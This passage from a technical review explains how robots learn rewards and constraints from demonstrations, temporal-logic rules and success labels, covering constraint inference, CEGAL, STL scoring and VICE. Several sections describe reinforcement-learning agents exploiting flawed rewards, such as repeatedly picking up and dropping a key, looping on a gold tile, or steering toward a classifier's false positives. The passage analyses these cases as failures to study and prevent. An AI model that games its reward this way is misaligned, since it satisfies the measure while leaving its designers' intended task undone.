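Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for limits on expected cost. Under mild conditions, an agent that obeys such a limit acts exactly like an unconstrained agent with an extra penalty in its reward. Behaviour reveals only the combined penalty, so if someone acts as though they lose 3 points for each unit of laptop exposure, b may be 3, or it may be 1 with the limit accounting for the other 2. With safety constraints, even unlimited data may no longer determine the reward up to potential shaping. They also show that transfer to any new dynamics and constraints requires knowing the reward up to a constant.

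Djeumou and colleagues' method has the same property because it compares the demonstrations with a policy that already obeys the rule. If the rule alone keeps the policy away from the laptop as much as the expert stayed away, the comparison gives no reason to increase b. For the robot to learn b, someone would have to record choices made while the ban was not in force.

### Checking each policy and learning from its failures

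A rule can also be used to test a policy. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) use a model checker, a program that calculates the probability that a policy will break a rule in a given model of the environment. They write their rules in a probabilistic logic related to LTL, which can express, for example, "the chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most 20%".

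Safe demonstrations were not enough to teach a safe policy in an experiment on an 8-by-8 grid, where the agent moved at random 20% of the time. The expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell, but the learner received 10,000 recordings in which the expert never entered one. The learned reward distinguished the goal from other cells, but did not distinguish unsafe cells from other low-reward cells. The resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell.

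The algorithm, CEGAL, starts from a policy that satisfies the rule, however badly it performs. It then learns a policy from the demonstrations and passes it to the model checker. A policy that passes joins a set of safe candidates. If a policy fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a set of unsafe trajectories whose combined probability is already above the limit. The learner next looks for reward weights that make the smallest value of this sum as large as possible:

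k × (expert's return − candidate's return) + (1 − k) × (safe candidate's return − counterexample's return)

At first k is 1, so the learner only imitates the expert. k falls after each failure, which gives more weight to avoiding the counterexamples, and resets to 1 after each pass. The algorithm stops when a safe policy is close enough to the expert or when lowering k further no longer helps. In the second case, it returns the safe candidate closest to the expert. On the grid, the learned policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell under a 20% limit and a 4.2% chance under a 5% limit.

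Zhou and Li also tested two standard control problems, with 2,000 safe demonstrations for each. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, and the rule forbids a large tilt when the cart is far to the same side. In mountain-car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 66 steps, and the rule limits its speed near the edges.

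| Policy | Cart-pole: chance of breaking the rule | Cart-pole: steps upright | Mountain-car: chance of breaking the rule | Mountain-car: steps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| Limit of 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | Never arrives |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | Never arrives |

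Moderate limits removed much of the risk but reduced performance somewhat, and strict ones made the task much harder or impossible. Zhou and Li built the models of both problems from sampled data, and the checker's guarantee applies only to those models. If the cart model is inaccurate, the real chance of breaking the rule may be higher than the reported figure.

### Grading the demonstrations

LTL gives only a yes or no for each trajectory. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to measured quantities, such as distance or tilt, and can set time limits. It also gives each trajectory a robustness score, which measures how far the trajectory is from the boundary between satisfying and breaking the formula. For the rule "always keep the tilt below 20 degrees", the score is the smallest value that 20 minus the tilt reaches. A delivery with a maximum tilt of 12 degrees scores 8, and one that reaches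 23 degrees scores −3. For an "eventually" rule, the score is the largest value instead of the smallest.

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, use these scores to rank demonstrations, so that the learner can use bad ones too. The person divides the rules into hard requirements, such as avoiding obstacles, and soft ones, such as arriving quickly, and records which rules depend on which. Rules that others depend on get more weight, and each demonstration's grade is the weighted sum of its scores. A demonstration that satisfies every rule adds positive reward to the states it visits. One that breaks a hard rule adds negative reward, but only to the states where the violation happened. The learner adds up these rewards, giving more weight to higher-ranked demonstrations, and trains a policy on the total. During training, it scores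 the agent's runs as they happen and stops any that break a hard rule.

On a 5-by-5 grid, this method used 3 demonstrations, one of them bad, while maximum causal entropy IRL used 70 good ones. On the 8-by-8 version of FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, this method used 5 and the baseline used 800. The difference was much smaller on mountain-car, where this method used 2 or 3 and the baseline used 10 to 20. These comparisons mostly show the value of the rules. The grid rules already identified the obstacles and the goal, while the baseline had to infer them from behaviour. Neither these comparisons nor one with hand-written rewards shows how much the few demonstrations contributed.

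The reward in this version stays fixed after the demonstrations have been graded. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, let the agent's own attempts join the demonstrations if they score well enough, and then infer the reward again. To discourage the agent from doing very well on one rule and badly on another, they score each run by

(sum of robustness scores) − λ × (sum of the differences between every pair of scores)

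where λ is now a weight between 0 and 1. Scores of 3, 0 and 1 have the same sum as scores of 2, 1 and 1. But the pairwise differences add up to 6 in the first case and 2 in the second, so with λ at 0.5 the totals are 1 and 3, and the more even run wins.

They tested this on simulated robot arms, using 5 demonstrations per task from agents trained on expert-designed rewards. For placing a cube, 4 of the 5 demonstrations succeeded, and the learned policy succeeded in 96 of 100 test set-ups. For opening a door, only 3 of the 5 succeeded, but the policy opened it in all 100 tests. Other methods with comparable results on the cube task used between 4 and 100 demonstrations, so whether this method needs fewer, and by how much, depends heavily on which method it is compared with. The argument that the policy keeps improving depends on the rules describing the task accurately and on at least one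 demonstration satisfying all of them. A more recent method, in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), uses STL to guide the training of robot policies when signals of success are rare.

### Filling in the blanks of a reward program

People often know which events matter in a task but not how much reward each should earn. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) lets an engineer write the reward as a short program with blanks for the numbers, which demonstrations then help fill in. Because the program reads the whole trajectory so far, it can reward an event differently depending on what came before.

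Their main example is Door-Key, a grid game in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The program has blanks for the rewards and penalties attached to events such as picking up the key, dropping it and reaching the goal. Some values let the agent score highly without reaching the goal. Suppose picking up the key earns 1 point, dropping it loses 0.4 and reaching the goal earns 10. The agent gains 0.6 points each time it picks up and drops the key, so after 17 repetitions it has more points than the goal would give. Giving the goal the largest reward doesn't prevent this. The engineer can prevent it with a symbolic constraint, a condition on the blanks, which requires the amounts for picking up and dropping an unused key to add up to zero or less.

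To fill in the blanks, the learner keeps a probability distribution over their values and trains an agent on the most likely program. A neural network learns to distinguish the agent's trajectories from the expert's, much as GAIL's classifier does. The learner then shifts the distribution towards programs whose high-reward trajectories the network classifies as the expert's, with a penalty for breaking the symbolic constraints.

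With 10 demonstrations of Door-Key, the method trained successful agents faster than the game's own reward, which the agent receives only at the goal. GAIL and another adversarial method scored close to zero. Reducing the demonstrations from 10 to 1 did not change how much training the agent needed, either in Door-Key or in a harder game with several rooms. In the hardest game, with locked rooms and hidden keys, the method worked about equally well with 6 demonstrations as with 10, but much worse with fewer. The learned programs also trained agents in larger versions of all three games.

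Zhou and Li give the clearest evidence that both the program and the demonstrations contribute, because they also tested them separately. In the several-room game, agents learned more slowly than with the game's own reward when the blanks were filled in at random, subject to the constraints. They learned faster when the values came from demonstrations. In the small Door-Key game, the learner also succeeded without any constraints, although it needed more training. The demonstrations were enough to avoid the key exploit there, and the constraints mainly reduced the training needed. In the several-room game, training was less stable with constraints that fixed only the signs of the numbers than with constraints that also compared them.

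### Where rules go wrong

Every rule depends on a detector for its propositions, and one error can affect the rest of a run. In the cup automaton, a single false report of a grasp changes the state from Start to Ready. If the robot then goes to the table empty-handed, the automaton records a success. Rules with "always" are vulnerable to false alarms. If a detector wrongly reports a spill in 1% of steps, independently each time, about 87% of clean runs of 200 steps will contain at least one false report. The grid experiments used exact labels, so they did not test the effect of detector errors. Djeumou and colleagues included a terrain sensor that was right 90% of the time, but their algorithm was given the sensor's error rate.

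An agent can also satisfy a rule without doing anything useful. The safest cart-pole policy lets the pole fall, because the cart then never moves far enough to break the rule. The safest mountain-car policy stays at the bottom of the valley. Adding an "eventually" condition rules out doing nothing, but it can leave other loopholes. A robot can satisfy the cup formula by grasping the cup, putting it back and going to the table without it. The formula F (table ∧ cup) would instead require the robot to be holding the cup at the table.

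The exact definition of "until" also matters. Under the usual definition, ¬gravel U goal requires the vehicle to reach the goal. Djeumou and colleagues use that definition but remark that their rule does not necessarily force the vehicle to get there. That is true only of a weaker version of "until", under which a vehicle that parks on the grass forever obeys the rule.

Sometimes no policy can satisfy the rule. Djeumou and colleagues' algorithm still produces a policy in that case, because it can fall short of λ by incurring a large penalty. Someone then has to check whether the policy reaches the required probability. CEGAL needs a safe policy to start, so an impossible rule is apparent from the beginning. A rule that can be obeyed but is incompatible with the task is harder to notice. With the 20% limit in mountain-car, CEGAL returned a policy that met the limit, but the car never reached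 the top.

Rules usually leave out how the robot should do the task. Puranic and colleagues' rules for moving a cube required only that it reach its target quickly. When the target was on the table, the robot learned to push or drag the cube there instead of lifting it. The researchers considered this acceptable, but it would not be acceptable with a full cup. A person would then have to add a rule about lifting or rely on the demonstrations to show that the cup should be lifted.

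Wen and colleagues tested how well demonstrations fill such gaps by removing the ban on red cells from their rule. The agent still learned to avoid red cells from most starting points and did only slightly worse overall, though its chance of success fell considerably in some cells near the obstacles. This worked because avoiding a red cell requires no memory. If the missing part of a rule concerns the order of events, the automaton lacks the states to track that order, and Wen and colleagues note that learning the reward from demonstrations cannot restore enough of those states.

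## Can the constraints themselves be inferred from demonstrations?

People can often state the goal of a task but can't write down everything a careful person avoids on the way. A driver may want to arrive quickly, for example, but few drivers could list every manoeuvre they would refuse to make. In constraint inference, the learner starts with a reward for the goal and demonstrations from an expert who pursues that goal within limits. It infers those limits from the chances to earn more reward that the expert passed up. Researchers also call this inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews the field.

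Demonstrations can reveal a constraint when the expert gives up some reward to obey it. They reveal much less about places the expert had no reason to visit, so a learner may wrongly treat those places as forbidden or as allowed.

### Explaining a detour with a ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the formula of maximum-entropy IRL, but they fix the reward and vary the set of bans, C. The probability of N demonstrations is then

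P(demonstrations | C) = (product of exp(R(τ)) over the demonstrations) / Z(C)^N

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that obey the bans. If any demonstration breaks a ban, the probability of the demonstrations is zero. Otherwise the numerator is fixed, so a ban can make the demonstrations more likely only by shrinking Z(C). The best ban therefore removes the trajectories that a reward-seeking agent would most probably take, without removing any that the expert took. Newer work, such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), still builds on the same exponential formula.

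In the mug example, suppose the robot knows only that shorter routes are better, so a route's return is minus its length. Route A has length 4 and passes the laptop, route B has length 6, and route C has length 8 and is the only one that passes behind the sofa. The person takes B every time.

| Bans | Predicted chance of route B | Misfit (−log of that chance) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 2.14 |
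| Behind the sofa | 11.9% | 2.13 |
| Past the laptop | 88.1% | 0.13 |
| Both | 100% | 0 |

Banning the laptop route makes each demonstration 7.5 times as likely. Banning only the sofa route changes almost nothing, because an agent with no bans would take it 1.6% of the time. The best fit comes from banning both. This problem is general, because a learner that may ban any combination of states and actions will always fit the demonstrations best by banning everything the expert didn't do.

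Scobee and Sastry's algorithm avoids this by adding one ban at a time. It predicts how an agent would behave under the bans so far. Among the states, actions and features that appear in no demonstration, it then bans the one that would appear in the largest share of the agent's trajectories. It repeats this until another ban would reduce the misfit between the predictions and the demonstrations by less than a chosen threshold. Scobee and Sastry prove that the trajectories this search rules out have at least 63% of the total probability of those that the best set of the same number of bans would rule out.

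After the laptop ban, a ban on the sofa route would reduce the misfit by another 0.13. A threshold of 0.2 would prevent this second ban, but the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main tests would not. More demonstrations make a mistaken ban less likely. If the sofa route is allowed, there is a 28% chance that ten recordings will all avoid it, but a hundred recordings will almost certainly include it at least once, which rules out the ban.

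In the experiments, the algorithm both missed true bans and inferred false ones. On a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the bans it inferred were correct, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so agents would rarely have made that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit was close but many of the bans were false. In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm, which started with a reward fitted to walks without the obstacle, detected the obstacle but also banned three free cells.

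This method works only if every demonstration obeys the constraint. If even one person cuts past the laptop, the learner can no longer infer the constraint, no matter how many others avoid the laptop.

### Learning a constraint with a neural network

A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so an algorithm cannot check every state and action. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of bans with a neural network that gives each state-action pair a number ζ between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean "allowed". Training alternates between updating the policy and this network.

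The policy update trains an agent to earn as much of the known reward as it can while keeping its expected violation, measured by 1 − ζ, below a very small budget. The agent maximises

return − λ × (expected violation − budget)

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, works like a price on violations. The algorithm raises λ while the agent is over budget and lowers it when the agent is under.

The constraint update then raises ζ along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the agent's, so the changes cancel where the two behave alike. If the agent takes a shortcut that the expert never took, ζ falls along the shortcut, and the next policy has to take a different route. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere to discourage unnecessary constraints.

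Anwar and colleagues first tested constraint inference on a small racetrack where the agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a gold tile. An agent trained only on the reward stepped back and forth on one tile and outscored the expert, who drove laps as intended. With constraints inferred from the expert, the agent matched the expert's performance without using this exploit. The method also matched the expert with the simulated half-cheetah and ant, which had to stay out of a region behind them even though moving backwards was easier. A version of GAIL that used the known reward did equally well on all three tasks.

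The ICRL and GAIL constraints learned from the ant gave different results when the researchers reused them for two other robots, a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an ant with two disabled legs. Agents trained with the ICRL constraint reached the expert's level. Agents trained with the GAIL constraint never entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint, because the GAIL constraint forbade too much. A violation rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right constraint.

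Some constraints allow occasional violations. A driver may brake hard now and then, but not several times on every trip. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) infers limits that an expert obeys on average across episodes, and tests the method on robots and real highway driving. For such limits, the size of the costs matters as well as how they rank runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out that two sets of costs can rank every run the same way but have different averages, so a policy might meet the limit under one and exceed it under the other.

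### Does ordinary IRL already do this?

ICRL searches for the cost of each action, λ and the policy in three nested loops. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the search for λ is often unnecessary. λ and the cost affect the agent's behaviour only through their product, so a learner that can scale the cost function by any positive number can learn the product directly and subtract it from the known reward. This is ordinary IRL with part of the reward fixed in advance.

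A comparison of basic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) used five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The constraints mostly limit how far a robot may go in one direction. The comparison measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation. Basic IRL earned at least as much reward as the benchmark's version of ICRL and broke the constraints less often. With three modifications, IRL also earned significantly more reward. The most useful modification penalised any cost that the learner assigned to the expert's states, since these should be safe.

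Unsafe demonstrations caused less trouble than they would for Scobee and Sastry's algorithm. On the half-cheetah, Hugessen and colleagues used datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the recordings contained a violation, and both IRL and ICRL still produced policies with almost no violations. IRL earned more reward on average, but the difference was statistically significant only at 20%. These comparisons don't show that IRL is better in general, because results varied widely between training runs and the two approaches used different reinforcement learning algorithms.

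Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that learning a correction to the reward takes less data than inferring a constraint, but the correction may not keep the agent safe in a new environment. Suppose the learner in the mug example gives route A, which passes the laptop, a penalty of 3. In the first room, route A then scores −7, so the robot takes route B, which scores −6. In a larger room, the safe route might have length 10 while the laptop route still has length 4. The robot would then go past the laptop, because −7 is better than −10.

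The two findings are compatible because Hugessen and colleagues propose reusing the learned function as a constraint, with a new λ for each task. In the larger room, any λ above 2 makes the safe route better. Ordinary IRL can therefore infer the constraints, if the next agent treats the learned function as a limit rather than a fixed penalty.

### Inferring rules about order and time

The methods described so far forbid individual states or actions, but some constraints depend on what happened earlier. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot on a grid that must reach a charging tile and avoid lava. If it steps in water, it must also visit a drying tile before it charges. The robot starts with the rules about charging and lava and has to infer the rule about water from demonstrations.

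The learner scores each candidate formula by comparing p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy it, with q, the probability that random actions would satisfy it:

score = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The score is zero if p, the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy the formula, is below q, the fraction of the time that random actions satisfy it. If every demonstration satisfies the formula, the score is log(1/q). A formula that random actions satisfy 1% of the time scores 4.6, while one they satisfy 90% of the time scores 0.1, because the first is much less likely to hold by accident.

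Given five demonstrations, the learner found exactly the right rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds. It could then join the new rule to the old ones with "and", which is harder to do safely with rewards. To show how fragile a reward can be, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for charging and avoiding lava. The reward worked on the original map, but when they removed one charging tile, the highest-return path went through the lava.

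This scoring also tends to favour rules that are too strict. If the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas and one implies the other, the stricter one always scores at least as high. The researchers limited the problem by generating the candidate formulas from a small grammar. Another weakness is that the score compares the expert with random actions, whereas Scobee and Sastry compare the expert with an agent pursuing the goal. A rule such as "never enter the far corner" could therefore score well even if nobody requires it, because an efficient traveller rarely goes there.

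*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) adds labels for acceptable and unacceptable runs. Its formulas combine clauses about what must always hold, what must eventually happen and the order in which things must happen. The learner assigns each formula a probability. When an acceptable run satisfies a formula, each extra clause in the formula doubles its support, because a run is less likely to satisfy more requirements by chance. A run whose label contradicts the formula cancels the support from about four runs that fit.

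One test used 71 recordings of people setting a dinner table, all of them acceptable. The true rule was to place the large plate before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. The result depended on the learner's initial assumptions about how tasks are organised. One version always ranked the true rule among its top five candidates. Another, which favoured longer sequences, also required the fork to come before the spoon, even after learning from all 71 recordings. People had placed them in that order in all but four recordings, so this version treated a common habit as a requirement.

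An expert labeled whether each of three objectives had succeeded in 24 simulated air-combat exercises. The learner predicted the labels of unseen exercises better than neural networks did, with F1 scores of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 against 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) However, the learner's formula for "lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft" also required shooting down 75% of the enemy. These two outcomes had often occurred together. A label can remove a false requirement like this only if someone records an acceptable run that breaks it. Shah and colleagues did not compare learning with and without labels on the same task, so the experiments don't show how much the labels helped.

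*ILCL* combines formulas with the alternating updates of ICRL. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that rules out as many of the agent's earlier trajectories as possible, with a penalty for long formulas. The learner then trains a new agent to maximise the known reward under that formula, using an automaton to keep track of history. It adds the new agent's trajectories to the earlier ones and repeats the search.

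The researchers gave ILCL 20 demonstrations for each of two navigation tasks, and 100 each for wiping a surface and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. It broke the true constraints less often than five earlier methods on all four tasks. In new environments, every earlier method broke them in more than 85.9% of episodes, except for one method on the wiping task, which often got stuck at the start. ILCL did better but still broke them in 63.3% of episodes on the peg task, though most of these violations were small. An episode counts as a violation if even one step breaks the constraint.

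Part of the problem came from the trained policy rather than the formula. In one peg example, only 11.2% of the trajectories that fully obeyed the inferred formula broke the true one. A real robot arm also inserted pegs into holes tilted at −25, 60 and 90 degrees, using a constraint learned from simulated holes tilted by at most 10 degrees. Each real hole required four more hours of training.

### Forbidden, unrewarding or out of the way

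Most methods assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the demonstrations, because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, demonstrations alone cannot separate rewards from constraints. Knowing the reward helps a learner tell a forbidden place from an unrewarding one, but a mistake in the assumed reward leads it to infer a false constraint. For example, if the person took route B to pass near someone, a learner that assumes only length matters would still infer a laptop ban.

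Even when the reward is right, constraints on out-of-the-way places are hard to infer. If the route behind the sofa had length 12 instead of 8, a person free to use it would do so in only about 0.25% of deliveries. A hundred recordings would then have a 78% chance of containing no example of it, so the learner would have almost no evidence about whether the route was forbidden.

This uncertainty causes problems when the goal changes. If the learner wrongly bans the space behind the sofa, the robot cannot fetch a magazine from there. If the space really is forbidden, perhaps because of a fragile vase, a learner that prefers small constraint sets will probably miss the ban, and the robot may drive into the vase when a new task makes that route the shortest.

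An inferred constraint can also depend on the expert's body or vehicle. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. For example, an expert driving an off-road vehicle avoids flipping over, but also avoids approaching a steep slope too fast to stop. The inferred constraint would therefore be too cautious for a vehicle with better brakes and not cautious enough for one with worse brakes.

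### Demonstrations of several tasks

Recordings of different tasks can settle some of these questions if the same constraint applies to every task. Suppose a second task has a route of length 3 behind the sofa and another of length 5 that avoids it. If the expert goes behind the sofa, the learner can rule out the ban. If the expert takes the longer route, that single recording is 8.4 times as likely with the ban as without it.

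Varied tasks therefore reduce both false bans and missed ones, and they are useful when they give the expert a reason to enter places where the constraint is uncertain. ILCL builds its alternating search on an earlier method for learning one constraint from several tasks, partly to avoid overly conservative solutions. The approach depends on the tasks sharing the same constraint. If people avoid the laptop only when the mug is full, a recording of someone carrying an empty mug past it would wrongly remove the ban, unless the learner's inputs also include whether the mug is full.

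## How far do success labels keep a learned reward on task?

Constraint inference works poorly in places that experts had no reason to visit. A success label gives the learner more direct evidence, because a person judges whether an outcome counts as doing the task. About a hundred to a thousand labelled images have been enough to train a success classifier for a single robot task.

Success labels keep a learned reward on task only while the classifier remains accurate in the situations that the policy creates. Training moves the policy towards whatever the classifier labels a success, including failures it mislabels. Even a correct outcome label gives no information about how the robot reached that outcome.

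### A classifier in place of a reward

A success classifier takes a state, often a camera image, and estimates the probability p that it counts as success. The usual reward is

reward = log p(success | state)

A state with p = 0.99 earns about −0.01, one with p = 0.5 earns −0.69, and one with p = 0.01 earns −4.6. Singh, Yang and colleagues point out in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) that the logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the robot some guidance before its first success. However, neural networks tend to jump abruptly from "failure" to "success", which removes this guidance. To smooth the jump, Singh and colleagues also trained their classifier on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match. In simulation, this greatly helped door opening and ball pickup but slightly hurt mug pushing.

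If the classifier gives a real success a low reward (a false negative), the policy may miss one good way of finishing the task, but if it gives a failure a high reward (a false positive), training steers the policy towards that failure. Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of a mug on a coaster and a mug elsewhere on the table, all taken with the robot's arm out of the way. An image in which the gripper hides the coaster is unlike any in the training set, so its score could be high by accident, like the reward for the wet floor that no demonstrator crossed.

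According to Singh and colleagues, a fixed classifier avoids this problem only if its examples of failure cover the whole state space. It is impossible to photograph every way of failing to put a mug on a coaster, so methods that address the problem collect examples of failure during training instead.

### Using the policy's own states as failures

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which needs only examples of success. It uses AIRL's classifier and training loop, with success examples in place of demonstrations. Once the policy starts producing images in which the gripper hides the coaster, those images therefore become examples of failure.

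If training converges, the learned function f recovers the log probability of success. Ordinary IRL treats every step of a demonstration as an example of good behaviour, so it needs whole demonstrations. VICE can instead assume that the person wants an event to happen at least once, so pictures of the event are enough.

This assumption also changes which policy is best. Suppose one plan has success probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 over three steps, and another has 0.4 at every step. The second plan scores higher under the usual reward, the sum of log p, which is −4.7 for the first plan and −2.7 for the second. But if the steps are independent, the first plan has a 92% chance of at least one success, compared with 78% for the second. Fu and colleagues tested both objectives on a simulated half-cheetah, using hand-written success probabilities. Its closest distance to the target averaged 0.97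 units when the objective was to succeed at least once and 2.01 when it was to succeed at every step.

They then compared VICE with a fixed classifier, whose failure examples came from a random policy, and with a reward that signalled true success. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, with the "at least once" objective.

| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
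|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged ant | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Arm pushing an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it ended up farther away than it began. VICE did better than the true signal on the two harder tasks, probably because the true signal stays at zero until the robot reaches the goal, while the classifier's output rises as the robot gets closer. But the ant's results varied widely between runs.

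VICE treats every state the policy visits as a failure, including real successes. With few examples, the classifier can learn to recognise the person's particular photographs and reject equally good results from the robot, so VICE needs many examples.

### Asking about apparent successes

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples by letting the robot ask a person for success labels. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the person one image from its recent experience, and the person says whether the task is complete. The method starts from photographs of the finished task, 80 for each real-robot experiment, and uses no full demonstrations.

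The robot asks about the image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success. Singh and colleagues found that asking about the most uncertain image, where p is close to 0.5, worked poorly, although this is a common approach in machine learning. Labeling an uncertain image might make the classifier's boundary more accurate, but the policy may never go near that part of the boundary. Most of the uncertain images are also ordinary failures, which the robot can collect without help. An image with p = 0.97 shows where training is already pushing the policy. If the person answers "no", the robot has found a false positive that it was about to exploit. If the person answers "yes", it has gained a success example, which is useful because successes are rare early in training.

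The full method, VICE-RAQ, combines these questions with VICE. A "no" adds nothing, because VICE already counts every visited state as a failure. A "yes" moves a real success into the set of positive examples, which corrects the weakness described above. Singh and colleagues tested each part separately on a robot arm that learned from camera images, with ten trials per policy.

| Task | Questions | Robot time | Fixed classifier | VICE only | Questions only | VICE-RAQ |
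|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in a gap on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The person labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states that the robot visited. With the same 80 photographs, the robot failed completely when the classifier was fixed and succeeded completely when training kept correcting it. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since later systems handle harder tasks, but they remain a clear example of classifier exploitation.

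### Predicting future success without a reward

Example-based control removes even the separate reward. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) train a classifier C to predict whether an action will lead to success at some later time, with sooner successes counting for more. The odds C / (1 − C) then estimate the discounted probability of future success.

For a success example, the classifier's target is 1. For any other step, the target depends on the classifier's own prediction one step later:

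w = C(next) / (1 − C(next))

target = γw / (1 + γw)

If C is 0.4 at the next step, w is 0.67. With γ at 0.9, the target is 0.375, or odds of 0.6. Each step back from success therefore multiplies the odds by γ, and repeated updates carry the prediction from the success examples back to the start of the task. The policy chooses the actions with the highest C. In simulation, this method learned to pick up a hammer and knock in a nail. None of six earlier methods, including AIRL and VICE, learned to do this.

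Eysenbach and colleagues also show that success examples have an identification problem like that of demonstrations. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs of a tidy room show objects on a high shelf and 20 show them on a low one. This could mean that the person tried the high shelf in 80% of attempts and both shelves are equally likely to count as success, or that they tried each shelf equally often and the high one is four times as likely to count as success.

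Every method of this kind therefore needs an assumption about what the person tried. Most assume that the person visited each state as often as the robot does, which is wrong if the person reaches high shelves easily and the robot does not. A more cautious version of example-based control optimises for the worst case over everything the person might have tried.

### Joining demonstrations to labels

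Outcome examples show a robot what to achieve, while demonstrations also show it how. Each demonstration supplies success labels too, because its last frames show the finished task and its earlier frames show an unfinished one. In *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations*, Mohtasib, Ghalamzan E. and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers this way from five demonstrations per task. The demonstrator guided a robot's arms through kitchen tasks and touched a sensor on its head when each was complete. In tests with new backgrounds and unfamiliar objects in view, a plain image classifier was right 82.4% of the time but recognised only 52% of real successes. A version that also learned to estimate progress through the task and to adapt to new scenes was right 97.3% of the time and recognised 91% of successes. Mohtasib and colleagues did not train policies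 on these classifiers, so they did not test how well the classifiers resist exploitation by a policy.

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a system that uses both success labels and demonstrations. The robot gets a positive reward only when a classifier detects a finished task. To build the classifier, the researchers typically collected 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure by steering the robot by hand, which took about five minutes. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate, and the researchers collected extra images where they noticed false positives or false negatives.

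Before practice begins, a person also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Half of each training batch comes from a store of demonstrations and half from a store of the robot's own attempts. During practice, the person can take over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck, and these corrections go into both stores. The person intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves.

HIL-SERL succeeded in every evaluation trial across tasks that included inserting computer memory, assembling furniture and flipping an object in a pan. Behavioural cloning with the same amount of human data averaged a 49.7% success rate, with 29% on inserting the memory and 2% on fitting a timing belt around two pulleys. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, but the belt took 6. The comparison shows the value of labelled practice as a whole, not the separate contributions of the classifier,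 the corrections and the learning algorithm. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses HIL-SERL as a baseline for a newer method on five real tasks.

### What a failed episode can teach

A failed attempt may contain thousands of good actions and one bad one, so discarding it would waste useful data, but copying all of it would teach the mistake. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence keeps such attempts in training. Its robot policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written command into movements. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then practises a particular task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure.

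The labels define a simple reward:

- 0 at the end of a successful episode
- a large negative number at the end of a failed one
- −1 for every other step

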